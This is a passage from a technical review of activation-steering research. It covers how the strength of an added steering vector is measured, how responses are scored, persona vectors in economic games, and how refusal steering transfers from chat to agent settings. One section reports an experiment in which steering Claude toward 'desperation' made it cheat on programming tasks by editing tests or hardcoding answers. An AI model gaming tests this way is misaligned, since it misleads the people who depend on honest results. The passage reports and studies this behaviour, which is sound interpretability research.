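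Hollowell then repeated the analysis on the token embeddings. The correlation was already 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for intensity. Much of the ordering by pleasantness is therefore present in the embeddings, while most of the ordering by intensity appears only after the model's layers process the text.

### Close rivals of the concept

Even without rated texts, an experimenter can predict an order by writing sentences that have some features of the concept and lack others. *The Pain Axis* (2026) did this for pain in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Sentences about pain often mention an injury, so a supposed pain direction might track injury instead. To test this, the study included sentences about injuries that don't hurt. Sentences about felt pain projected far higher than these. Sentences about someone else's pain projected lower than those about felt pain but were still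 easy to separate from the controls.

The models' outputs followed a similar pattern. After a sentence about a numb injury, the models tended to continue with "nothing" rather than "pain", but "pain" was still about 50 times as probable as after an ordinary sentence. Mentioning an injury evidently made both the activations and the output somewhat more pain-related, even when the injury was numb.

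*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested how much of this could be reproduced with static word vectors, a far simpler method that gives each word the same vector in every context. A pain direction built from these vectors separated pain sentences from everyday statements with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. It also placed painless injuries well below pain, with average readings between −0.67 and −0.07 standard deviations, compared with about +0.7 for pain. Static vectors cannot represent what a sentence as a whole describes, so this ordering must come from the individual words.

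The static direction did much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71, and the language models outperformed it. This comparison is therefore better evidence about the models than the one with painless injuries. The same baseline would be worth running on the drug-dose prompts. Those prompts differ only in the number, so any rise in a static reading would have to come from the number vectors.

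### Predicting what the model does next

Researchers can also compare a projection with the model's later behaviour. If the projection just before an answer reflects how strongly a trait is active, it should predict how strongly the answer shows that trait.

Work on persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits, provides the vectors and scored answers needed for such a test. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a pipeline from Chen and colleagues in which a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging a trait and one discouraging it. It covered 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", with five pairs each. For each trait, it generated 2,400 answers under each kind of prompt, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (trait absent) to 100 (strongly expressed). The trait vector was the difference of means between the encouraged and discouraged answers.

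The study used the scores to discard traits for which the two kinds of prompt produced a gap of less than 50 points. One could also treat the scores as a graded outcome and correlate the projection at the end of each prompt with the score of the answer that follows. But a high correlation could come entirely from the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Suppose three discouraging prompts give projections of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 10, 14 and 10, while three encouraging prompts give projections of 7, 8 and 9 and scores of 80, 84 and 80. The correlation is 0.96 across all six prompts but zero within each kind. In this example, the projection separates the two kinds of prompt, which the experimenter could already tell apart, but doesn't help predict which answers within each kind will show more of the trait.

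The correlation within one type of prompt is therefore the more demanding test. It is also the one that matters for monitoring a deployed model, where the aim is to notice a shift that nobody requested.

The same caution applies to a test of preferences that Hong repeated. The Anthropic study had listed 64 activities in eight categories, from helpful to unsafe. Hong had Llama choose between every pair and converted the choices into a preference score for each activity. Separately, Hong read the emotion vectors while the model processed a question about how it would feel about each activity. Preference scores had a correlation of 0.70 with readings for "content" and −0.71 with readings for "hostile". In Claude, the corresponding correlations were 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". In Llama, 139 of the 171 emotions had correlations stronger than 0.3 in either direction, compared with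 about three expected by chance.

These correlations pool all 64 activities, and average preference differs greatly between categories, from 1,292 points for helpful activities to 621 for misaligned ones. A direction that only separated harmful activities from harmless ones would therefore predict preference well, even if it could not rank two helpful activities. Correlations within each category would test this, but with eight activities in each they would be very noisy. Despite the accurate reading, preferences mostly moved the opposite way from the prediction when Hong steered the model by adding the vectors.

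*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) suggests that asking a model what state it is in can fail completely as a check on a projection reading. The study injected pain and sadness directions at three doses and asked about the result in five ways, in three configurations, for 90 combinations. The models did not name pain significantly more often in any combination than they did from the text alone. Adding a direction necessarily raises the projection onto it, so the readings must have gone up without a matching change in the reports.

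Injecting the direction for anger changed the model's top answer in up to 18% of trials, but injecting one random direction changed it in 37%. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the model is reporting the injected concept. Injection creates artificial states, and a model might more accurately report the states that ordinary text produces.

### Readings that peak in the middle

Nearly all these tests check for a steady rise or fall, so they can miss a reading that peaks at a middle dose. Suppose five evenly spaced doses give readings of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The reading depends entirely on the dose, yet the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both zero. An experimenter who kept only directions with a strong correlation would discard this one.

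The way a researcher selects individual neurons can also affect whether a model appears to represent quantity monotonically. Some neurons might respond most to a particular quantity, such as numbers around 50, and less to smaller or larger ones. If a researcher selects neurons by how well a straight line fits their responses, the selected neurons will look monotonic because the method excludes the others. Selecting neurons by how much their response varies across numbers, whatever the pattern, would include both monotonic neurons and those that peak at a particular quantity.

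In the drug-dose test, projection could plausibly peak at an intermediate dose. "Worried" might rise as the dose goes from safe to doubtful, then fall as "terrified" replaces it. Scherbakov and colleagues' selection rule would miss such a direction because it compares only the lowest and highest amounts. The four curves with weak correlations in Hong's results could be flat, noisy or peaked, since any of these shapes can produce a weak correlation.

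A difference-of-means direction has a related limitation. When it is built from the two extremes of a scale, anything specific to the middle cancels out or never enters the calculation. Lyngbaek and colleagues' result shows that moderate inputs can still fall between the extremes along such a direction, but not that the direction captures everything the model represents about moderate sentiment. Plotting the reading at every dose, and building a second direction from the middle group against both extremes, would reveal a peak that the original direction cannot.

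<!-- Note for the editor, not part of the section: I did not draw on S7 or S10. The researcher's notes say the tool barred this paper and said not to seek it elsewhere, and they ask you to confirm its use; I saw no confirmation. Anthropic's dose test is told from your brief, the earlier sections, S2 and S8, so its other templates are incomplete. Earlier sections already cite the paper, so your decision may affect them too. No pages were supplied for the persona-vector correlations, the numeric self-report study, Heinzerling and Inui, or the 2026 number-neuron finding. I left those results out rather than give them from memory; the passages on within-prompt correlation and on peaks are general reasoning. -->

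## Measuring the dose and the response

A steering curve plots a model's output against α, but α alone does not determine how strongly the added vector acts. An α of 2 may change one model's text slightly and ruin another's. The choice of response measure also matters, because the same change in behaviour can look like a steady rise on one measure and a sudden jump on another.

### Three units of dose

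Researchers usually state the size of the added vector in one of three ways:

| Unit | Added vector | Meaning of one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficient, α | αv | The gap between the two group means that define v |
| Length, s | s v/‖v‖ | One unit of distance in activation space |
| Fraction of the residual norm, c | c‖h‖v/‖v‖ | A vector as long as the activation itself |

With a raw coefficient α, the dose also depends on the length of v, which comes from the data. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves its vectors at their original length to preserve this scale. The drawback is that texts with a starker contrast in the concept tend to give a longer v, and so a larger dose at the same α.

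Rescaling v to length 1 removes that dependence but doesn't account for the length of the model's own activations. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied the same protocol to two models, adding vectors of length 8 to 14 in Llama and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma. The paper attributes most of this gap to a difference in scale between the two sets of directions, but its formula divides each direction by its length, which should cancel any such difference. A more likely explanation is that Gemma's activations are much longer. Under either explanation, the lengths are not evidence that one model is easier to steer than the other.

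Stating the dose as a fraction of the residual norm (the length of the activation h) allows for this. The steering equation becomes

h′ = h + c‖h‖v/‖v‖

and a raw coefficient converts to c = α‖v‖/‖h‖. There is a good reason to use a relative measure. Each layer of a typical transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before processing it, so a vector of fixed length has less influence when the rest of the stream is longer. If v is at right angles to h, a c of 0.1 turns the activation by about 6 degrees and a c of 1 turns it by 45.

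*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which steered a vision-language model with emotion directions, rejected this unit. At the steered layers, the activations had average lengths of about 244 to 391, while the directions had lengths of 33 to 59. A vector as long as the activation would have been about seven times as large as any contrast in the data, and the paper predicted that it would produce degenerate text. This is a good argument against c = 1 but not against the unit, since a c of about 0.14 adds the same vector as α = 1. For a given model, layer and direction, changing the unit only relabels the horizontal axis, but the choice matters when comparing curves from different models or layers.

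*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) made such comparisons, varying c from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It also tested methods that do not add a vector, including one that rotates the activation and others that blend the original activation with an edited version. Their doses are angles and mixing weights, which have no direct equivalent in c.

### Layer and token position

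The norm of the residual stream tends to grow with depth, so the same raw coefficient can be a large dose at one layer and a negligible one at another. Raj therefore reported a relative dose, the norm of the added vector divided by the average norm of the activations at that layer. Across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, this relative dose had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with how much steering worsened the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text.

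The same relative dose can still have different effects at different depths. In another test, Raj steered one behaviour and measured the others, keeping the relative dose at 0.20 at seven depths. The average change in the probability of the target answers was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a more drastic difference in a 2-billion-parameter model, where the residual norm was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The study scaled its vectors with this norm, so the same relative dose added a vector 2.5 times as long at layer 24. There, the output lost coherence and the study could no longer measure how steerable different directions were. The paper attributes this to the longer vectors, but layer 24 is also close to the output, where few layers remain to correct a disturbance.

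Another option is to define the dose by how much it disturbs the model, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Raj did this for the disturbance-matched random controls, adjusting each vector's length until its KL divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's. This worked for 94.7% of the random vectors overall but only 82% in Mistral. However, this dose is itself a measure of output, so even a very long vector counts as a small dose if its direction has little effect on the model.

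The dose also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the smallest coefficient that corrupted most of the outputs:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | 3 | 3 |
| Whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Output only | 50 | 80 |

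A coefficient of 10 would be far too strong for the first two settings and fairly weak for the others. The number of steered tokens does not explain this pattern, because the limit was the same for steering up to 32 output tokens as for steering a single prompt token. The outputs stopped at 32 tokens, so the limit for steering the output might be lower in longer texts. A language model labeled the outputs as corrupted or not, and its labels agreed with a human's on 94% of 102 examples.

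Token positions can affect even a dose that looks properly normalised. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took its directions from the final token of each text but scaled them by the average norm over all positions, including padding, the filler tokens that make texts in a batch equally long. Calibrating on texts of different lengths could therefore change the dose without changing the stated strength.

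### Does steerability grow with model size?

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They define steerability as the size of the effect at a chosen layer and strength, rather than as the slope of a line. They built difference-of-means directions for concepts such as Paris, with neutral sentences as the negative group.

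The first procedure was simple and used one raw coefficient, one fixed layer and the probability of the target's first token as the response. Across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect grew with every increase in size, which made steerability appear to emerge with scale. But the length of the concept direction v ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the residual norm, with no clear relation to model size, so the same raw coefficient gave one model more than twice the relative dose of another.

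Wu and colleagues then repeated the test under four rules:

1. Choose the layer, the strength and any other setting on one set of concepts, and measure the effect on a different set.
2. State the strength as a fraction of the residual norm.
3. Check that the effect is specific. Adding the Paris direction must raise the log-probability of Paris words relative to Tokyo words, adding the Tokyo direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither.
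4. Compare each score with the scores from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report a confidence interval.

Wu and colleagues used 24 concepts and measured the response on six neutral prompts, such as "My favourite … is". They split the concepts into four groups, used three to choose the best of 15 combinations of layer and strength, and tested that combination on the fourth. Steering had a positive effect in every model. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The increase was therefore no longer statistically significant, although a moderate rise remains possible. They estimate that ruling out a rise of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

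Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling the concepts and not the models. The average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1, listed from the smallest model to the largest. A straight line through these averages has a slope of about 0.3, with a standard 95% interval of roughly −3.7 to +4.3. The data therefore provide very little evidence about whether larger models are easier to steer. The models also come from separate training runs, so a trend across them could reflect differences in training as well as size.

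Choosing the layer using held-out concepts made a large difference. The best layer was always about 80% of the way through the model, and between 0.71 and 1.00 of concepts passed the specificity checks. When Wu and colleagues instead used a layer two-thirds of the way through and set c to 1, the share that passed was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 in the five models. Someone who saw only the second set of numbers might conclude that steering stops working in larger models.

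The apparent growth depended on how the response was measured, as well as on the raw units of dose. When Wu and colleagues kept the raw coefficient and the fixed layer but measured Paris words against Tokyo words, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. The interval just includes zero, so this is weak evidence that the trend disappeared.

With comparable units, the steering curves followed an inverted U. As c rose from 0 to 8, the effect grew, peaked at a low or intermediate strength, and then fell as steering degraded the model's predictions. Examples of generated text suggest that the useful range is narrower than these curves imply. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the Paris direction at c = 0.2 moved a story about someone drinking coffee to a Parisian street with a view of the Eiffel Tower. At c = 0.35, the model repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The weakest non-zero strength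 in the main experiment was 0.25, and for models with 24 billion parameters or more it was 0.5. Some of the measured effects may therefore occur at doses that would ruin a longer text, and log-probabilities on short prompts would not reveal this damage. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that equal fractions of the residual norm may not affect the model equally.

### Logit differences and probabilities

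For a choice between two answers, the logit difference d determines the probability of the target answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose that steering changes the logit difference in a straight line, d = −4 + 2α:

| α | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

Each step adds 2 to the logit difference, but the probability rises by 0.10, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.10, so the straight line becomes an S-curve. A reader who saw only the probabilities might think that the model barely responds to weak steering, then responds suddenly and then saturates, although every step has the same effect on the logit difference. The order of the responses is the same on both scales because P always rises with d. A test that checks only whether the response is monotonic will therefore give the same result with either measure for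 a single input with two possible answers.

Across several inputs, the average logit difference can rise while the average probability falls. Suppose steering raises the logit difference from −10 to −4 on one question and lowers it from 1 to −1 on another. The average logit difference rises from −4.5 to −2.5, but the average probability of the target answer falls from 0.37 to 0.14. The large change on the first question barely affects the average probability because the target answer to that question remains very unlikely.

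Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend looking at several measures but trust the logit difference most. Their guide concerns patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another prompt, but the same reasoning applies to steering. The logits are roughly linear in the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

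The choice of response measure can change a study's conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts about a subject. In one version of the experiment, the last token of the subject's name had more effect than the middle tokens when measured by probability (1.74 times as much), but less when measured by logit difference (0.77 times as much).

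Logit differences can make damage to the model look like successful steering, especially when the steering is strong. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an intervention that damages the model tends to make its predictions more uniform. If the model initially prefers the other answer, this moves the logit difference towards zero. In the table above, damage alone could explain the rise from −4 to 0, but not the rise from 0 to 4.

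The logit difference also leaves out every other token the model could produce. Suppose the target answer has a probability of 0.40 and the alternative 0.20, and steering changes these to 0.10 and 0.02. The logit difference rises from 0.7 to 1.6, even though the model is now much less likely to give the target answer and has an 88% chance of producing something else. Reporting the combined probability of the two answers would show this.

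In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues defend the logit difference by noting that the two highest logits in their multiple-choice prompts consistently belonged to the answer letters A and B, so other tokens were not a serious concern. They also cite earlier work which found that once a model has written A or B, the rest of its answer usually agrees with the letter. The earlier finding links the logit difference to text that explains a multiple-choice answer, but it does not show that the model would behave the same way without a list of options.

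### Multiple choice and free text

Researchers usually measure steering in free text by asking another language model to rate each answer. Gao and colleagues, who found steering vectors that followed answer letters, compared multiple-choice scores with these ratings. They recreated three of Panickssery and colleagues' directions in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Three judge models rated 918 answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180.

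The multiple-choice and free-text measures agreed only for hallucination, which increased on both. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no clear change in free text, where the average effect was −0.13 with an interval from −0.54 to +0.18. For sycophancy, the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the ratings rose by 1.11. The two tests used different scales and doses, so their effect sizes are not comparable, and the difference in doses could explain some of the disagreement.

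Raj found a similar mismatch for refusal. His vectors generally moved multiple-choice probabilities in the intended direction, but adding the refusal vector slightly lowered the average refusal rating in free text, from 2.62 to 2.51 on a scale of 0 to 4. He did not check the judge against human ratings. He also excluded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each never ended, so the ratings leave out some of the worst failures.

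A judge can assess a whole answer, but it may give high scores for language associated with a trait even when the model's decisions do not change. Observing a choice with consequences, such as how much money the model gives away, directly tests whether its decisions change.

### Persona vectors in games

Sun and Zhang (*Persona Vectors in Games*, 2026) compared judge ratings, projections and choices in Qwen 2.5 7B. To build an altruism vector, they had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. They kept the pairs of answers in which a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the altruistic answer at least 50 out of 100 and the other below 50. The vector was the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers at layer 20.

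They then had the model play six games from economics. In the Dictator Game, for example, it receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the first experiment, they changed only the instructions. Ratings and projections rose together when the instructions encouraged altruism, and games with higher ratings also tended to have higher projections. Instructions to be selfish barely changed either measure compared with no instructions. The model may be selfish by default in these games, or selfishness may lie along a different direction from altruism.

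In the second experiment, Sun and Zhang added multiples of the vector from −5 to 5 at layer 20. The added vector raises the projections at that layer automatically, so the useful comparison is between ratings and choices:

| Vector and game | Change in α | Judge's rating | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism, Dictator Game | 0 to 3 | Rises | Gift rises from $15 to $55 |
| Altruism, Apology Game | 0 to 5 | Triples | Offer rises by 50% |
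| Altruism, Dictator Game | Below −2 | No clear rise | Gift rises |
| Forgiveness, Trust Game | Increasing | Rises | Model sends less money |

In the Dictator Game, both measures support the altruism vector at moderate positive doses. The model's vocabulary also changed. From α = −3 to α = 3, "utility" fell from 1.5 to 0.02 uses per answer, and "kind" rose from 0 to 1.1.

In the Apology Game, the model decides how much to pay a player who lost $100 because of the model's actions. The gap here is harder to interpret because offers cannot exceed $100. An offer that starts at $50 can at most double, while a rating that starts at 20 can triple. Comparing percentage increases may therefore exaggerate the difference between what the model wrote and what it did.

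The forgiveness results are stronger evidence of a split because the two measures moved in opposite directions. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much to invest with a player who kept all the money last time. At high α, it wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent around $30, which was less than it sent without steering, yet the judge rated these answers as very forgiving. The model's choices also became less forgiving in a game where it could pay $5 to make another player lose $15 as punishment. That change is harder to describe as caution than a small investment, which could be a cautious form of forgiveness.

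The judge that rated these answers had also selected the answers used to build the vectors. If it tends to rate forgiving language as forgiving behaviour, the vectors may encode the language, and the ratings would not reveal the mistake. Sun and Zhang suggest using human raters or a different judge. They tested only one model. At high doses its answers became less coherent, and the stated reasoning sometimes did not match the final choice.

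*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) found a similar separation in simulated negotiations. When both negotiators were steered, buyers differed clearly in how often they expressed gratitude, apologised and made indirect requests, but neither the agreement rate nor the price differed significantly. This result would count as a failure for a generosity direction, which should affect the price, but not for a politeness direction, which only needs to change the wording.

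## Monotonic responses and how to summarise them

Some steering curves rise steadily across the whole dose range. Sofroniew and colleagues found a clear example in reward hacking, where a model passes a task's tests with a trick that defeats their purpose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven programming tasks with tests that no genuine solution could pass. The model could say so or cheat, for example by editing the tests or writing the expected answers into its program. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the cheating rate from about 5% at a strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1, where strength is a fraction of the residual norm. Steering with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

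General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the change in rate. Damage depends mainly on how much of the vector is added, so if it were the cause, steering at −0.1 and +0.1 would probably have changed the rate in the same direction. The agreement between the "calm" and "desperate" vectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they partly oppose each other. For example, adding "calm" directly lowers the model's logit for the word "desperate".

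One task asked for a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python's built-in function can. Most of the test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. It cheated in 30% of unsteered runs, in every run with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none at −0.05. The cheating rate on this task rose from 0% to 100% within half the dose range, so the gradual rise in the overall rate may come partly from tasks that change sharply at different doses.

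Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of a run steered towards desperation in which the model cheated but its text had no clear signs of emotion. A judge rating only the tone of the answer would have missed the effect.

### Nearly straight curves

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found nearly straight dose-response curves. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues built a difference-of-means direction for each group from about 200 short scenarios and rescaled it to length 1. They then steered 14 models at seven doses, from −0.2 to +0.2 of the residual norm, and had them rate statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. The response was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, so it could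 change by a fraction of a point.

In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slopes were:

| Foundation | Points gained per unit of α | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | Above 0.97 |
| Fairness | 0.191 | Above 0.97 |
| Sanctity | 0.187 | Above 0.97 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | At least 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.041 | At least 0.90 |

R² is the share of the variation in the response that a straight line accounts for, so a value of 1 means every point lies on the line.

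Yu and colleagues tried every layer and kept only those whose curves had an R² of at least 0.90, a p-value of at most 0.05 and a positive slope. They then chose the layer with the steepest slope. The p-value condition was redundant, because with seven points an R² of 0.90 already implies a p-value below 0.002. Of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 had at least one layer that passed.

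That count is weak evidence that the directions represent moral foundations. Even random vectors give nearly straight lines at small doses, and about half of those lines slope upwards, so a random vector would probably pass in at least one of the 32 layers. The steepness of the slopes is better evidence, but it is probably overstated because the same questionnaire was used to choose the layer and to measure the effect.

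Both failures came from the instruct version of Qwen3 30B. The model also scored only 26% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Yu and colleagues scored both tests from the probabilities of the next token, so the failures may come from how they read this model's answers rather than from the steering.

The doses were also small. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Yu and colleagues report an overall slope of 1.42 points per unit of relative dose, so the strongest dose moved the rating by about 0.28 points. A curve that covers so little of a five-point scale can depart only slightly from a straight line. They kept the doses low to protect the model's other abilities. At the doses they used, MMLU scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, but at twice the maximum dose one model lost 5.2 points.

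### Steerability as a slope

Reducing each curve to one number makes it possible to compare many vectors. Tan and colleagues defined steerability as such a number in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered with multipliers of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, averaged the logit difference over all inputs at each one, and fitted a line by least squares, the method that minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Steerability is the slope of that line. If y(α) is the average logit difference at multiplier α, the slope for this grid works out as

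s = [1.5 (y(1.5) − y(−1.5)) + (y(1) − y(−1)) + 0.5 (y(0.5) − y(−0.5))] / 7

The unsteered response y(0) does not affect steerability. If the response curve is a straight line, the outermost pair of doses contributes 64% of the total and the innermost pair only 7%. Steerability therefore depends most on the strongest doses, where steering is also most likely to damage the output.

Very different curves can have the same slope:

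| α | Straight line | Jump at zero | Responds only to adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.17 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.17 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.17 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 3 |
| **Slope** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **R²** | 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| **Spearman correlation** | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

The three vectors have similar slopes but behave differently. Subtracting the last one has no effect, so it would be useless for suppressing the concept. Reporting R² next to the slope gives some warning of such differences, and the filter Yu and colleagues used would have rejected both nonlinear curves.

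Changing the range of doses can also change the slope. Tan and colleagues tried different ranges of multipliers and found the same overall trends in steerability, which suggests that their comparisons between datasets do not depend on stopping at 1.5. This doesn't show that the trends would hold over a much wider range, where a curve that levels off would have a shallower slope.

Averaging over inputs before fitting the line also hides inputs that respond in the opposite direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope measure but adds the share of inputs on which steering lowers the logit difference.

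### Rank correlation

The Spearman correlation between α and the response measures how consistently the response rises or falls as α increases, even if the relationship isn't linear. It doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a high value means little unless the effect is also larger than that of random vectors.

Rank correlation can also measure whether inputs keep their order under steering. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, tested this with words that imply more than they strictly mean. "Some" strongly suggests "not all", whereas "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". When Cho steered all the word pairs towards the implied meaning by the same amount, their order had almost no correlation with the unsteered order (−0.02 to 0.05 in four models). When Cho varied the dose according to a grading of the pairs, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39, though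 some of that order probably came from the doses. Cho also measured the edited activations rather than the model's output, so the edit largely guaranteed the average shift towards the implied meaning.

### The dose needed to reach a threshold

Another way to summarise a curve is to give the smallest dose that produces an effect of a chosen size. *Look Before You Steer* did this for features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The study looked for features related to refusal, added them one at a time, and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts.

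At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 features reached the threshold. The non-zero coefficients tested were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20, and 87 of the 88 features reached it at 2, 3 or 5. A feature that needed 3.1 would count as needing 5, so the thresholds are rough. The keyword search used to count refusals caught 57.5% of them. If it missed the same share at every dose, a measured rise of 10 points was really a rise of about 17.

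Features that never reach the threshold are hard to include in an average. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 features did not reach it at any dose. The reported average of 4.83 includes only the other 54, so it makes the features at this layer look easier to steer than they are. A median over all 100, counting those that never reached the threshold as "above 20", would avoid the problem as long as more than half the features reach it.

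The study mainly tested whether one can predict a feature's threshold without steering. It measured how crowded each feature's neighbourhood was by averaging the feature's cosine similarity with the 50 most similar features in the dictionary. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need smaller doses. The Spearman correlation between crowding and threshold was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, −0.29 and −0.51 at two layers of Gemma 2 2B, and about −0.2 at two layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The relationship weakened at the deepest layers tested in both Gemma models. In Qwen3 8B, the layout of the dictionary predicted which features would reach the threshold at all, but not which would reach it at smaller doses.

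The proposed explanation is that adding a feature also adds to its neighbours, the features that point in similar directions. If two features of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding α times one of them also adds αc along the other. If the neighbours also promote refusal, a smaller dose should be enough. One could test this directly by steering with the neighbours and checking whether refusal increases.

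For now, crowding is useful mainly for deciding which features to try first. It predicted their order moderately well, but a regression for predicting the threshold's size did little better than guessing the average.

### Potency and efficacy

A threshold dose doesn't measure how large the effect becomes at higher doses. One vector might raise refusal by 10 points at a dose of 2 but never by more than 12, while another needs a dose of 5 to reach 10 points but raises refusal by 90 at higher doses. Pharmacologists would say that the first vector is more potent, meaning that it needs a lower dose to produce a given effect, and that the second has greater efficacy, meaning that its maximum effect is larger.

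To measure both, one can fit a curve with four parameters: a floor, a ceiling, a steepness k and a midpoint called the EC50. For doses above zero, the usual form is

response = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (EC50/α)^k)

When α equals the EC50, the denominator is 2, so the response is halfway between floor and ceiling. A lower EC50 means greater potency. The distance from floor to ceiling measures efficacy, and a higher k makes the rise steeper.

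Comparing two settings at a single dose cannot separate potency from efficacy. Suppose that in ordinary chat a vector has a floor of 0, a ceiling of 1, an EC50 of 5 and a steepness of 4. In another setting, either the EC50 might rise to 6 or the ceiling might fall to 0.65:

| Dose | Chat | EC50 rises to 6 | Ceiling falls to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

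At a dose of 5, the effect is 65% of its size in chat whether the EC50 has risen or the ceiling has fallen. More steering would solve the problem only if the EC50 had risen, so someone who measured only that dose couldn't tell whether to use more.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Researchers usually calibrate steering in chat, but companies increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task in steps and call software tools. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, examined the practice of comparing the two settings with one ratio, the effect of steering in the agent setting divided by its effect in chat.

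Pinto gave each model the same 200 requests in both settings, swept the dose and fitted a four-parameter curve to the rate of coherent refusals. Such a fit needs doses on both sides of the midpoint, so Pinto required at least five doses covering at least a fourfold range. Only one of the 25 pairs of sweeps in Pinto's earlier data met this rule. With vectors that induce refusal, the midpoints were:

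| Model | EC50 in chat | EC50 as an agent | Agent ÷ chat | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 | +0.78 to +1.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 | −13.7 to −10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 | −1.3 to +0.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 | −945 to −806 |

As an agent, Llama needed about 21% more steering to reach the midpoint, while Qwen2.5 7B needed 37% less. Gemma's midpoint shifted by almost the same relative amount as Qwen's. In raw units it moved 72 times as far, but only because Gemma's doses were on a larger scale.

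The ratio of effects depended heavily on the dose at which Pinto measured it. In Llama it rose from 0.07 at low doses to 1.11 at the highest, and in Qwen2.5 7B it fell from 10.05 to 0.84. The choice of dose could therefore make either model look easier or harder to steer as an agent. The ratio was 1.00 at a dose of 9 in Llama and 1.04 at a dose of 53 in Qwen, although the midpoints had moved in opposite directions. Both doses are well above the midpoints, and once the effects in both settings are close to the same ceiling, their ratio is close to 1 wherever the midpoints are.

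The fitted ceilings differed by no more than 0.013 between settings. Pinto does not conclude from this that efficacy was the same. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so two settings could share a ceiling even if steering pushed much harder towards refusal in one of them.

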